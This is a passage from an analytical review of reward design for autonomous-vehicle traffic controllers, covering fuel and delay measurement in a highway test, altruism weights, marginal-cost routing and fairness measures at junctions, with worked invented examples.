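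The method could also underestimate the benefit. Smoother flow passes from one driver to the next, so people 300 to 600 metres behind a controlled car probably benefit as well. Comparing the two groups would then miss the part of the benefit they share.

### Fuel per hour and fuel per mile

The cameras can't measure fuel. Software sorts each vehicle into one of several types, and a formula of the kind used in the reward estimates its fuel rate. Jang and colleagues plot this instantaneous rate, which is fuel per unit of time. A slower car can burn less fuel per hour and still need more for the same trip:

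| Invented example | Speed | Fuel per hour | Fuel for 10 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind a controlled car | 30 mph | 1.0 gallon | 0.33 gallons |
| Further back | 40 mph | 1.2 gallons | 0.30 gallons |

The nearer driver burns 17% less fuel per hour but 11% more per mile. Average speed was lower close behind the controlled cars, which alone could explain some of the reported drop in fuel use. At high speeds, slower driving can also save fuel per mile, as it did with the low-speed controller in simulated free flow. Only the fuel saved by braking and accelerating less would be a benefit of smoother traffic.

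Lee and colleagues do calculate fuel per distance, for all vehicles in blocks of 200 metres and ten seconds. Their maps show higher consumption inside the waves, which supports the idea that removing waves would save fuel. But they do not compare drivers by how far they were from a controlled car, so neither analysis shows whether drivers behind one used less fuel for the same trip.

Neither paper gives a percentage saving for the highway test. The 9% gain in Jang and colleagues' conclusion comes from simulation. Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, said in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that such cars would not eliminate congestion but would significantly cut fuel use, and that the benefits "apply to all vehicles on the road". The published results don't yet support such a broad claim.

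### Travel time, lane changes and ramps

Drivers close behind the controlled cars had a lower average speed, which means they took longer to cover each mile. This follows because the cameras record each vehicle roughly 24 times a second, so slower vehicles contribute more points per mile, and the average over all points equals total distance divided by total time. It is unclear whether the controlled cars caused the delay.

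Jang and colleagues explain the lower speed by the gaps that the controlled cars open to absorb waves, but opening a gap takes only a short period of slower driving. A car that drove 1 m/s slower than the one ahead, at around 20 m/s, would fall about 340 metres behind over the 4.2 miles. A lasting difference in speed requires either that other drivers keep moving into the gap or that traffic near the controlled cars was more congested to begin with, and the pooled averages don't show which. In the first case, drivers behind the controlled car lose time, while those who overtake it may gain some. In the second, the controller may not have delayed anyone.

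Following individual drivers would help, but the camera data make this difficult. The software often loses a vehicle between groups of cameras or under a bridge, so the average trajectory lasts 18 seconds and covers 311 metres. At that length, a drive through the whole stretch would break into about 22 pieces. The published results therefore contain no travel times for complete trips. Even if the average driver gained time, the results don't show how many drivers lost it.

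Drivers who change lanes are especially easy to miss. When impatient drivers overtake a controlled car, the group close behind it loses some of its fastest drivers and probably those who minded the delay most. This would also lower the group's average speed. The results have no separate figures for drivers who had to brake when someone moved into a gap.

For people entering the highway, the relevant cost includes the wait on the ramp, which the comparison by distance leaves out. Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Cruising*, include such waits in a simulation of two kilometres of Interstate 24 with a merge. They argue that controllers which set each car's speed separately are ineffective on multi-lane roads because lane changes are unpredictable, and propose that a central system ask cars near a merge to leave more room. They count a driver's time from the planned moment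 of entry:

driver's speed = distance driven / (exit time − planned entry time)

The score is the average percentage change in drivers' speeds compared with a simulation of human driving only. If a driver hasn't left when the simulation ends, the end time replaces the exit time. A highway test can't produce this score because it can't measure each driver's speed both with and without the controller.

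This measure penalises a controller that holds many cars outside the road, but it can still favour stranding one driver, although Veksler and colleagues say it makes blocking traffic unviable. In the earlier ramp example, 20 drivers speed up from 25 to 30 m/s, a gain of 20% each, while the stopped driver's loss approaches 100%, so the average is a gain of about 14%. No driver's loss can count for more than 100%, however long the wait, so it would take four stranded drivers to cancel the gains of the other 20.

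## How much weight should a controller give to drivers it does not control?

A reward can count only the controlled car's own trip, everyone's trips equally, or some mix of the two. It can also penalize the car for the delay it causes others, which requires an estimate of how traffic would have moved without the car. This choice affected the CIRCLES controller, which reliably saved fuel for the drivers behind it only after the team added those drivers' fuel use to the reward.

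Researchers call a car selfish if its reward covers only its own outcome, and altruistic if the reward also covers other people's. Both terms describe the reward formula, not the passengers. Passengers in an altruistic car may not know that it lengthens their trip to benefit other people.

### The social value orientation angle

Many designers set the mix with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much a person weighs other people's outcomes against their own. It is an angle, φ:

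reward = cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × others' outcome

An angle sets how much the car's reward depends on its own outcome and how much on other drivers' outcomes. At 0° only the car's own outcome counts, at 45° the two count equally, and at 90° only the other drivers' outcomes count. A negative angle would reward the car for harming other drivers.

Suppose a controlled car on the main road approaches a ramp where a human driver wants to merge. It has three options, with invented delays:

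| Option | Own delay | Others' total delay | Reward at 0° | Reward at 45° | Reward at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its speed | 0 s | 12 s | 0 | −8.5 | −12 |
| Ease off to open a gap | 3 s | 4 s | −3 | −4.9 | −4 |
| Move into a slower lane | 10 s | 2 s | −10 | −8.5 | −2 |

The car keeps its speed at 0°, eases off at 45° and changes lanes at 90°. Easing off delays everyone by a total of 7 seconds, while the other two options each delay them by 12. The fully altruistic car (90°) therefore wastes as much time as the selfish one (0°), because changing lanes takes it 7 seconds longer than easing off and saves other people only 2. Easing off earns the highest reward at any angle between about 21° and 74°, so in this case the designer doesn't have to choose the angle precisely.

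The angle means little unless the designer also states whether "others' outcome" is a sum or an average. If the reward averages delay over 20 other drivers, the 12 seconds become 0.6, and the car keeps its speed even at 45°. With that average, counting all 21 people equally requires an angle of about 87°.

An angle also fixes only the ratio of the two weights. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a single scale of this kind does not distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's outcome, including their own. It also points out that drivers usually can't observe where other people are going or how urgently, so they can consider only things like other people's safety and comfort. The idea is still used, for instance in *Learn2Drive* (2025), which builds a similar parameter into a controller that regulates traffic with a single car.

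### A reward that includes the neighbouring cars

Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, applied the angle to a controlled car that merges from a ramp into simulated human traffic. The car can change lanes anywhere along a 200-metre merging lane. With v as its speed, the two outcomes are:

own outcome = (1/13) × v + (4/13) × min(speed of car ahead − v, 0)

others' outcome = (15/389) × gap size − (6/13) × distance from the middle of the gap + (8/13) × min(v − speed of car behind, 0)

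The "min" terms are zero unless the merging car is faster than the car ahead or slower than the car behind. The penalty for a crash is 20. The "others" are only the two drivers on either side of the gap. The formula measures how comfortable the merge is for them, but not how long it delays anyone.

Even at 45°, the designer's other weights matter. The penalty for each metre per second by which the car is too slow for the driver behind is eight times the reward for each metre per second of the car's own speed.

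Poots trained a policy at each of three angles and tested each one in 100 merges:

| | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicts (somebody brakes hard) | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| Average merging speed | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |
| Merging car would hit the car ahead within 10 s at constant speed | 0% | 3% | 9% |
| Car behind would hit the merging car within 10 s at constant speed | 5% | 0% | 0% |
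| Far from the middle of the gap | 19% | 6% | 36% |

The selfish car cut in front of faster drivers. The fully altruistic car merged fast enough for the driver behind but often closed in on the car ahead, and in four of its seven conflicts it had to brake hard. This happened because Poots counted the penalty for driving faster than the car ahead as part of the merging car's own outcome, so the penalty disappears at 90°, even though the driver ahead doesn't want a rear-end collision either.

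The results support including the neighbours in the reward, but they're weaker evidence for choosing 45° in particular. With only 100 merges per angle, the difference between two conflicts and seven could be due to chance.

### A penalty for making someone brake

A courtesy penalty is simpler, because the designer only has to specify the behaviour that bothers other people. In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) subtract 5 from a car's reward when it makes another car brake hard. They also subtract 1 from a joint reward for every sudden brake within 50 metres of the merge point, whoever caused it. For comparison, a car earns between 5 and 20 for getting through safely.

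In 100 random scenarios, the trained car always merged without a collision. In 95 of them, every car got through without any penalty, which Hu and colleagues call a perfect success. An earlier version, trained only to follow the right-of-way rules, succeeded in 93 scenarios, 64 of them perfectly. It always yielded when it was on the merging road, which held up the cars behind it. In the perfect runs, the average speed across all cars was 17.5 m/s with the full reward and 13.8 m/s with the rule-following version, so the controlled car did not gain by slowing the others.

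The courtesy penalty may not account for all of the improvement, since the full version also had a second stage of training among cars that react to one another. The other cars in the test ran copies of the learned policy, so the result provides little evidence about driving among humans.

The penalty also does not apply to gentle braking. Hu and colleagues want the car to infer how cooperative other drivers are and to "exploit their willingness of cooperation". In one of their examples, a merging car without the right of way speeds up, and the car on the main road slows down to let it in. A driver who readily yields could lose a little time at every merge without lowering the controller's reward.

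### Cars with a share in human drivers' outcomes

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, put four controlled cars on a simulated highway with 20 human drivers, while another vehicle tried to merge. Their reward splits the "others" in two with a second angle, θ:

reward = cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × (sin θ × other controlled cars + cos θ × human drivers)

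The reward sets θ to 45°, which gives the controlled cars and the human drivers equal weight. The human drivers' part depends on their speed, and nearby drivers count more. All the controlled cars also receive a bonus when the merging vehicle joins the highway. This bonus has about ten times the influence of the other terms, so the cars mostly learn to help that one driver merge.

In simulation, when the controlled cars were selfish or counted only one another, a human driver failed to merge in most runs and crashed at the end of the ramp. When the cars' reward also counted human drivers, only 12.2% of merges failed. One car learned to slow down and hold back the traffic behind it while the others sped up to open a gap. This took all four cars, and when only one had the altruistic reward, 74.4% of merges failed. Toghi and colleagues designed the scenario so that no car could succeed alone,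 so the 74.4% shows that a lone altruistic car can fail to help, but not how often that would happen in general.

They trained cars at many values of φ and found the fewest crashes and failed merges somewhere between fully selfish and fully altruistic. Their companion paper, *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021), describes how the car's behavior changes as it becomes more altruistic. A weakly altruistic car brakes to hold back traffic, then speeds up and passes the merging vehicle. A strongly altruistic one keeps blocking the cars behind it until the merge is safe. The merging driver gets onto the highway in both cases, but the strongly altruistic car gives up more of its own progress and delays the cars behind it for longer.

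Toghi and colleagues raise the objection that a whole group of drivers has to slow down for one person. They answer that both the human drivers and the controlled cars travelled further, on average, than in runs where the controlled cars were selfish. But the selfish runs include many crashes, which probably shortened those distances. Each run also lasts only 18 seconds, too short for the slowdown to reach drivers far back in the line. Their answer is convincing for the group as a whole, but they give no figure for the drivers directly behind the blocking car.

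### Which car caused the delay?

When many cars share one reward, it is hard to tell how much each car's actions contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It affected the controlled cars at the bottleneck, because one car waiting alone barely changed the outflow.

Suppose 400 controlled cars are learning which route to take, and each one's choice raises or lowers the total travel time by about 20 seconds. If they choose at random, their combined effect varies from day to day by about 20 × √400 = 400 seconds, which is 20 times the effect of a single car. Averaging over n days reduces this noise only by a factor of √n, so a car would need about 400 days before the noise was as small as its own effect.

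Hu and colleagues deal with this by comparing the action a car took with the others it could have taken. A second neural network estimates the joint reward of all the cars. Suppose the estimate is 12 for the actions the cars took. If it averages 10 over all the actions this car could have taken, with the other cars' actions unchanged, the car gets credit for 2. The method works only as well as the network's estimates.

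Marginal cost is a more direct answer. It is the delay that one car adds to everybody else:

marginal cost of a car = sum over all other drivers of (travel time with the car − travel time without it)

In a simulator, the designer can run the same day again with the car removed and everyone else on the same routes. The car's reward is then

reward = −own travel time − β × marginal cost

where β sets the weight of other people's delay. If β is 1, the two terms add up to the total travel time of all drivers minus what the others' total would have been without the car. That last quantity is the same whichever route the car takes, so it can't distort the choice. Subtracting it removes most of the noise, and the car is left with a reward for reducing total travel time.

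### Marginal cost in route choice

*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a small network with two routes. The shorter route ends at a yield sign, and the slightly longer one has priority. Twenty-two simulated human drivers all settle on the shorter route, which is best for each of them and for the group as a whole. Ten of them then switch to controlled cars, which must learn their routes from scratch.

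With selfish rewards, the controlled cars did not reliably find the shorter route again. Depending on the training algorithm, they averaged 62–66 seconds per trip and the human drivers averaged 64–70 seconds. With marginal cost in the reward, the controlled cars took 58–59 seconds and the human drivers 51–52.

The experiment shows that marginal cost gives a car a clearer signal to learn from. It does not show that altruism itself is beneficial, because individual and common interests do not conflict in this network, and a selfish car that learned well would have made the same choice.

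The researchers also simulated the French town of Saint-Arnoult, where the two interests conflict, with 10 controlled cars among 111 travellers. Six of the ten had shorter trips with marginal-cost rewards than with selfish ones, and four had longer trips. The ten together saved about 7 seconds, nearly all of it from one car. The total for all 111 travellers fell by 5 seconds out of 27,494, so the human drivers as a group gained nothing, and the fall in the total was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

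*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, gives better evidence. It simulated 1,035 drivers in the German city of Ingolstadt, with 40% of the cars controlled. The table compares travel times with those before the controlled cars arrived. A positive number means shorter trips.

| Reward | Human drivers | Controlled cars | Everyone |
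|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| Marginal cost for all controlled cars, β = 0.1 | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |
| Marginal cost for the 10% with the most influence | −1.50% | +3.78% | +0.61% |
| Marginal cost for a random 10% | −1.60% | +3.75% | +0.54% |

Selfish routing shortened the average trip but lengthened human drivers' trips. Marginal cost routing removed about a third of that increase. The controlled cars also gained another 0.05 points, but this is far smaller than the variation between runs, so the safest reading is that helping the human drivers did not hurt the controlled cars.

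Doubling β to 0.2 helped the human drivers by another 0.1 points, but the controlled cars lost 1.3 points and the total got worse. This is surprising because, in theory, the total should keep improving until β reaches 1. A likely explanation is that removing one car from a busy simulation can change many other trips more or less by accident, so a larger β gives the controlled cars a noisier reward to learn from.

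The method also requires a lot of computation. With 414 controlled cars and 10,000 simulated days of training, it takes 4.14 million extra simulations. Applying marginal cost only to the 40% of controlled cars with the most influence cuts this to about 2.5 million, including the runs needed to identify those cars, and keeps about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers. The marginal cost has to come from a simulator because nobody can repeat the same real traffic with one car removed.

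### The same formula for a friendly or a hostile fleet

Both studies use RouteRL, software for simulating daily route choices. The Coexistence Project, which documents it, describes a fleet's behaviour with four weights:

reward = −(w₁ × own time + w₂ × own group's average + w₃ × other group's average + w₄ × everyone's average)

Suppose a quarter of all cars are controlled, and one of them has three routes to choose from. This example greatly exaggerates the effects of the car's choice to keep the arithmetic simple.

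| Route | Own time | Controlled cars' average | Human drivers' average | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 min | 12 min | 20 min | 18 min |
| B | 12 min | 12 min | 16 min | 15 min |
| C | 15 min | 13 min | 24 min | 21.25 min |

The project's six types of fleet would choose as follows:

| Fleet | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | Route with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
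| Collaborative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Competitive | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | A |
| Social | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| Altruistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | C |

The malicious car spends five extra minutes on the road to delay human drivers by four minutes. Its software could differ from the altruistic car's in only two numbers.

The selfish, collaborative and competitive cars all take route A, so a city that saw only the cars' routes could not tell whether the operator was indifferent to human drivers or wanted to slow them down. A fleet can also do harm without putting a negative weight on human drivers, as the selfish fleet in Ingolstadt did.

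### Would people buy an altruistic car?

Buyers may resist cars that sacrifice their interests for other people's. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) surveyed people about cars that minimise total deaths in a crash, even at the expense of their own passengers. Participants approved of such cars but were less keen to buy one, especially when they imagined family members inside. They also disapproved of a law requiring them, and said it would make them less likely to buy a self-driving car at all. Buyers may well be more generous about traffic, since a few seconds' delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a life, but delays happen every day and buyers could notice them.

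Payment might help. Joe-Wong (2023), in *How self-driving cars and human-driven cars could share the road*, proposes toll exemptions and parking discounts for people who use altruistic cars. In the simulations she describes, the benefits appear when self-driving cars make up 20–50% of traffic, so early buyers would need compensation for sacrifices that did not yet help anyone much.

A small sacrifice may be enough. Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, in *Altruistic Autonomy*, assume that passengers will accept a trip up to some multiple of the quickest one available, for example 20% longer in exchange for a cheaper ride. In one case covered by their theory, a very small concession prevents a long delay for everyone. Suppose three roads take 10, 11 and 60 minutes when clear, human drivers exactly fill the first, and controlled cars would exactly fill the second. If the controlled cars' passengers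 accept 11 minutes, everyone arrives in 10 or 11. If they insist on the quickest road, they congest the first one, which then carries fewer cars. The second road can't hold all the cars displaced from the first, so some have to use the third. Selfish drivers take the third road only if the other two are just as slow, so everyone's trip takes 60 minutes.

The gains were smaller in a simulation of four roads that were more ordinary. Total delay fell by 14% compared with the best selfish outcome when passengers accepted trips up to 25% longer. Accepting trips up to 50% longer increased the reduction only to 16%.

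### Free riders and bad estimates

Other road users could take advantage of altruistic cars. In Ingolstadt, when only the most influential 10% of controlled cars had marginal cost in their reward, their own trips became 0.18% longer than before the fleet existed, while the selfish controlled cars gained 4.21%. The fleet's average gain of 3.78% does not show this difference. Most of the gap comes from choosing the cars whose routes mattered most to everybody else. When the researchers chose the 10% at random, the altruistic cars still gained 3.45% and the selfish ones 3.78%. An owner would have little reason to resent that smaller gap, but might reasonably object to having a car in the group chosen for its influence.

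Human drivers could learn to exploit altruistic cars too, for example by forcing their way in ahead of any car they expect to yield. The simulated drivers in these experiments cannot learn to do this. In the route-choice studies, their habits are fixed before the controlled cars begin to train.

How altruistic a car should be also depends on how accurately it estimates other people's delays. If a car gives up ten seconds to save another driver an estimated twenty, but the driver saves only five, total delay increases. *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (2021) calculates the weight that keeps total delay lowest in the worst case when these estimates are inaccurate.

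Less altruism may also be enough. On the single-lane ring, a car rewarded only for its own speed still removed the waves. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) investigates how far self-interested controllers with a simple reward can produce such collective gains. Where the car's interests coincide with those of other drivers, a selfish reward avoids the problem of buyers' consent. But these interests often conflict at a ramp, as the selfish cars in Toghi and colleagues' simulation showed.

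### A large loss inside a good total

Whatever weight a controller gives other drivers, many small savings can still offset one driver's long wait when delays are summed, and some formulas make this worse. In the 2025 route-choice study, Psarou and colleagues passed each driver's delay through tanh, a function that flattens out at 1, so that extreme values would not dominate training. If the delays are in seconds, a delay of 1.2 seconds counts as 0.83, while delays of 21 seconds and one hour both count as 1.00. This may make training more stable, but it gives a car that has already delayed someone by a few seconds almost no reason to avoid delaying them further.

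Bıyık and colleagues instead place a limit on each trip. A passenger who agreed to a 20% longer journey never gets one that is 50% longer, however much time this would save other people. Human drivers, who have not agreed to longer journeys, always have one of the quickest routes. The limit may make the total delay somewhat higher.

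## How can a reward be fair to side roads and merging cars?

A reward that counts every car's speed equally can still produce unfair traffic. Klimke, Völz and Buchholz (2023), in *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic*, simulated a crossroads where a major road with priority meets a quieter minor road. A central planner commanded all the controlled cars, and its reward weighted the speeds of human-driven and controlled cars equally. The planner learned to stop controlled cars on the major road far back from the junction so that human drivers on the minor road could cross with no traffic in their way.

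This scored well because the reward included speed but not right of way. Suppose three human drivers are waiting on the minor road while a controlled car, with a human driver behind it, approaches on the major road at 10 m/s. If the two cars on the major road keep going, the five speeds add up to 20 m/s. If they stop and the other three cross at 8 m/s, the total is 24 m/s. Stopping far back probably helps because simulated drivers who have to yield will wait for any car close to the junction. The planner also lacks information about which way a human driver will turn, and a controlled car standing 50 metres away can't collide with anyone in the junction.

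The passengers in the stopped car and the drivers stuck behind it were delayed, although they had the right of way on the major road. Klimke and colleagues describe a strong disturbance on the major road whenever a human-driven car appeared on the minor one. On the blocked on-ramp, the merging drivers lost out instead, so a reward can be unfair either to traffic on the main road or to cars joining it.

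Klimke and colleagues added a penalty for stopping too early:

penalty per step = −0.01 × distance to the stop line in metres

The penalty applies to a controlled car that has no vehicle ahead of it and is moving at less than 1 m/s. If several cars qualify, only the one farthest from the line counts. The penalty is 0.5 per step for a car stopped 50 metres back and zero for a car stopped at the line. Controlled cars can therefore still give way, but the penalty encourages them to do so close to the junction, where they can set off again as soon as it clears. However, a car can avoid the penalty altogether by creeping along at 1.1 m/s.

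With the penalty, average speed on the minor road rose considerably as the share of controlled cars grew. Average speed on the major road fell slightly, except when all cars were controlled. Delays shrank about as much for human drivers as for controlled cars. But these averages don't show how long the most delayed drivers waited.

### Measuring fairness

Researchers use several measures that depend on how waits are spread among drivers or among approaches (the roads or lanes leading into a junction):

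- The **longest wait** is the wait of whichever driver waits longest.
- The **99th-percentile wait** is the time within which 99% of drivers get to go.
- **Starvation time** is how long an approach goes on getting almost no chance to go. Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, measure it as the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds.
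- The **variance of queues** is the average squared difference between each approach's queue and the mean queue. It is zero when all queues are equally long.
- **Maximising the worst-off outcome** means choosing the policy under which the worst-off person does best. For waiting times, this is the policy with the shortest longest wait.
- **Jain's index** comes from *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, which applies it to computer networks. It is 1 when everybody gets the same amount and 1/n when one of n people gets everything.

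For waiting times w₁ to wₙ, the formula for Jain's index is

index = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (n × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²))

Suppose 480 cars an hour arrive on a main road and 120 on a side road, so eight out of ten drivers are on the main road. The table compares three invented controllers using Little's law (the average queue equals the arrival rate times the average wait).

| | Main road first | Compromise | Equal waits |
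|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of the 8 main-road drivers | 5 s | 15 s | 55 s |
| Wait of the 2 side-road drivers | 70 s | 45 s | 55 s |
| Mean wait | **18 s** | 21 s | 55 s |
| Longest wait | 70 s | **45 s** | 55 s |
| Jain's index of the waits | 0.32 | 0.75 | **1.00** |
| Is the side road starved? | Yes | **No** | **No** |
| Average queue, main road / side road | 0.7 / 2.3 cars | 2.0 / 1.5 cars | 7.3 / 1.8 cars |
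| Variance of the two queues | 0.69 | **0.06** | 7.6 |

Putting the main road first scores best on the mean wait, the compromise scores best on the longest wait, and equal waits score best on Jain's index. These measures correspond to three of the views of fairness that Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *FairSCOSCA*, their work on traffic lights. A utilitarian wants the best total, a follower of the philosopher John Rawls wants the worst-off to do as well as possible, and an egalitarian wants equal shares. Riehl and colleagues find that most research on fair traffic lights uses egalitarian measures. *C-EQ-ALINEA* (2026) reports the same about ramp meters, the lights that limit the rate at which cars enter a highway.

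Egalitarian measures can give a better score when everyone waits longer. In the example, equal waits have a higher Jain's index than the compromise, although everybody waits longer. The index always rises when unequal shares all grow by the same amount. That makes sense for money, since a given gap matters less when everyone has another $60, but not for waits. If the controller that puts the main road first makes every driver wait another 60 seconds, its index rises from 0.32 to 0.90. Even for goods that people want more of, *How to measure efficiency?* (2007) points out that the allocation with the highest Jain's index may leave room to increase somebody's share without reducing anyone else's.

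The other measures have weaknesses too. If one driver in 1,000 waits for an hour, the 99th-percentile wait doesn't change. The longest wait rises to 3,600 seconds, but it depends on a single driver and can vary a lot between runs. Starvation time is zero for an approach where the average wait is 59 seconds all day. Reporting only one of these measures can make quite different controllers look fair.

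Riehl and colleagues note that long waits can also cause accidents, because drivers who find a wait unfairly long are more likely to run a red light.

### A reward with a penalty for unequal queues

Research on controlled vehicles took up fairness late. The 2018 Flow benchmarks scored controllers by average speed, delay and outflow. On a poster for the benchmarks, Vinitsky and colleagues listed fairness as future work, asking, "Can RL find the social optimum without unfair penalties?" Islam and Li's December 2025 paper is one of the more direct attempts to answer that question.

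They compare their controller with an earlier one from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles*. In both systems, a controlled car within 30 metres of a junction without traffic lights decides whether to stop or go, and human drivers queue behind it. Wang and colleagues' reward depends on the average wait w in the car's own direction, divided by 200 seconds:

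reward = w if the car goes, −w if it stops, and a further −1 if going conflicts with other traffic

This reward gives a car a stronger reason to go after its own long wait, which partly protects it from getting stuck. But the reward doesn't count the waits of cars coming from other directions. A controlled car on a busy road gives way to avoid a conflict, and gains nothing directly from letting a side road clear.

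Islam and Li keep this structure and add two terms:

reward = own-queue term − 0.2 × variance of queues − 0.5 × threat − 1 if a safety rule overrides the car

In Wang and colleagues' system, the variance covers the straight-ahead and left-turn traffic streams from each of four roads, eight in total. The threat term applies only when the car decides to go. It rises with the number of vehicles about to enter the junction on conflicting paths and reaches its maximum of 1 at five vehicles. It therefore penalizes the car for taking a risk even if nothing goes wrong.

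Islam and Li tested the controller on a simulated network of 18 real intersections in Colorado Springs, with 40–90% of vehicles controlled. They ran each setting ten times for 1,000 seconds and measured the last 500 seconds of each run. They also tested a version with a routing system that makes roads with too few controlled cars look shorter on the cars' maps, so that some controlled cars take those roads, with detours of up to 20%.

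| Share of controlled vehicles | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Longest starvation** | | | | | | |
| Wang and colleagues | 437 s | 344 s | 270 s | 272 s | 330 s | 375 s |
| Islam and Li | 243 s | 255 s | 229 s | 196 s | 192 s | 139.5 s |
| Islam and Li, with routing | 281 s | 211 s | 177 s | 109 s | 152 s | 70 s |
| **99th-percentile wait** | | | | | | |
| Wang and colleagues | 151 s | 128 s | 143 s | 88 s | 102 s | 128 s |
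| Islam and Li | 107 s | 103 s | 95 s | 71 s | 84 s | 61 s |
| Islam and Li, with routing | 126 s | 96 s | 70 s | 55 s | 64 s | 48 s |

Under the earlier controller, whose reward had no explicit fairness term, starvation lasted between 270 and 437 seconds, and it got worse again as the share of controlled vehicles rose from 70% to 90%. At the 90% share, Islam and Li's reward reduced starvation to 139.5 seconds, 63% less than under the earlier controller.

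Islam and Li also compare both controllers with ordinary traffic lights and human drivers. In that case starvation lasted 500 seconds, the whole measurement period, so it may have continued for longer. They call this complete gridlock, but it is more likely that a few approaches were stuck while most of the network kept moving, since 622 vehicles finished their trips in that time and the average wait was only 7.1 seconds.

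### What did fairness cost?

Making the reward fair did not worsen traffic by most of Islam and Li's measures. With 40% of vehicles controlled, the average wait was 5.7 seconds, compared with 6.4 under the earlier controller. At 90% it was 3.7 seconds, a third lower. More vehicles crossed each junction, and about as many finished their trips. Fuel use was higher at five of the six shares of controlled vehicles, but only by up to 1%.

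Islam and Li argue that a neglected queue can grow until it blocks other traffic, so preventing starvation also keeps the network moving. This is plausible where junctions are close together. In the invented example, however, the compromise raises the mean wait from 18 to 21 seconds, because no queue gets long enough to block other traffic.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fairness on efficiency, because the new reward changes two things at once. The threat term reduced conflicts at 90% from 20.6% to 2.9% of the cars' decisions to go, and this alone could have shortened waits. The fairness term might have reduced efficiency by less than the threat term increased it. Islam and Li did not test a version with only one of the two terms, which would have separated their effects.

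The queue penalty is also small, which adds to the doubt. If queues are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their variance can't exceed 0.25, so the penalty is at most 0.05 per step. On Wang and colleagues' scale, an average wait of 10 seconds in the car's own queue counts as much as this maximum penalty.

The results at 40% suggest that the queue penalty did matter. Starvation fell by 45%, but conflicts were nearly the same under both controllers, at 15.7% and 16.5%, so fewer conflicts can hardly explain such a large drop.

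Routing had a clearer trade-off. At 40%, it raised the number of vehicles crossing each junction by 9%, but the average wait, the 99th-percentile wait and starvation all got worse. Sending scarce controlled cars to one junction takes them away from another. At 60% and above, routing improved all three measures, although part of the improvement came from sending some passengers on longer routes.

The average waits also omit much of the delay. Islam and Li count only the time vehicles stand still within 30 metres of a junction, which is room for about six cars. The seventh driver in a side-road queue has no recorded wait until the cars ahead have moved. Under traffic lights, the average delay compared with free-flowing traffic was 47 seconds, nearly seven times the recorded wait. In long queues, where unfairness is worst, the true waits must be longer than the published ones.

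### Equal queues do not mean equal waits

A penalty on unequal queues treats approaches alike, but it can make drivers on a quiet road wait longer than drivers on a busy one. In the invented example, four times as many cars arrive on the main road as on the side road. If main-road drivers wait 15 seconds, their queue averages two cars. For the side road's queue to average two cars as well, its drivers have to wait 60 seconds, four times as long.

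This is why the controller with equal waits has the worst variance of queues. A designer who chooses equal queues is choosing, perhaps without noticing, to let quieter roads wait longer. That might still be acceptable, since stopping a busy road delays more people.

A lone driver on a side road has even less protection. The car counts as a queue of one whether it has waited ten seconds or ten minutes, so the penalty doesn't grow with the wait. If the other approaches are empty, the variance is close to zero. The own-queue term does grow with the wait, but only a controlled car can act on it, and the lone car may have a human driver.

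Yan, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning*, put waiting time directly into the reward. Their controller receives this amount for every vehicle that gets through the junction:

reward for one vehicle = 0.946 + 0.0027 × travel time in seconds

A vehicle that leaves after 20 seconds earns 1.0, and one that leaves after 390 seconds earns 2.0. Releasing one driver who has been stuck for six and a half minutes is therefore worth as much as releasing two who have just arrived. Yan and Wu's outflow reward, by comparison, gives every vehicle the same credit.

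The discount factor keeps the controller from delaying vehicles to collect the larger reward for late ones. It is 0.98 per second, so holding a car for another second lowers the value of its reward by about 2%, or 0.02 for a reward of 1, while the extra travel time adds only 0.0027. The controller always does better by releasing a given car sooner, but when it has to choose between cars, a longer wait raises the reward for letting a driver through.

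Other systems raise the weight of long waits more steeply. When Riehl and colleagues' traffic lights extend the green phase of the busiest road, they reduce the extension by an amount that grows exponentially with the total waiting time of the cars held at red. This can cancel the extension but can't shorten the original phase. *C-EQ-ALINEA* describes an earlier ramp meter, BEEN, that penalises ramp delay more heavily the longer drivers wait. A steep penalty protects individual drivers better, but it could let one badly measured wait dominate the decision.

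### Would this work with only a few controlled cars?

Islam and Li tested no fleet smaller than 40% of traffic, while the CIRCLES fleet made up only 2–4% of highway traffic. Their results might not carry over to a fleet that small, because the controller may not have a car in the right place or may lack information about which vehicles are waiting.

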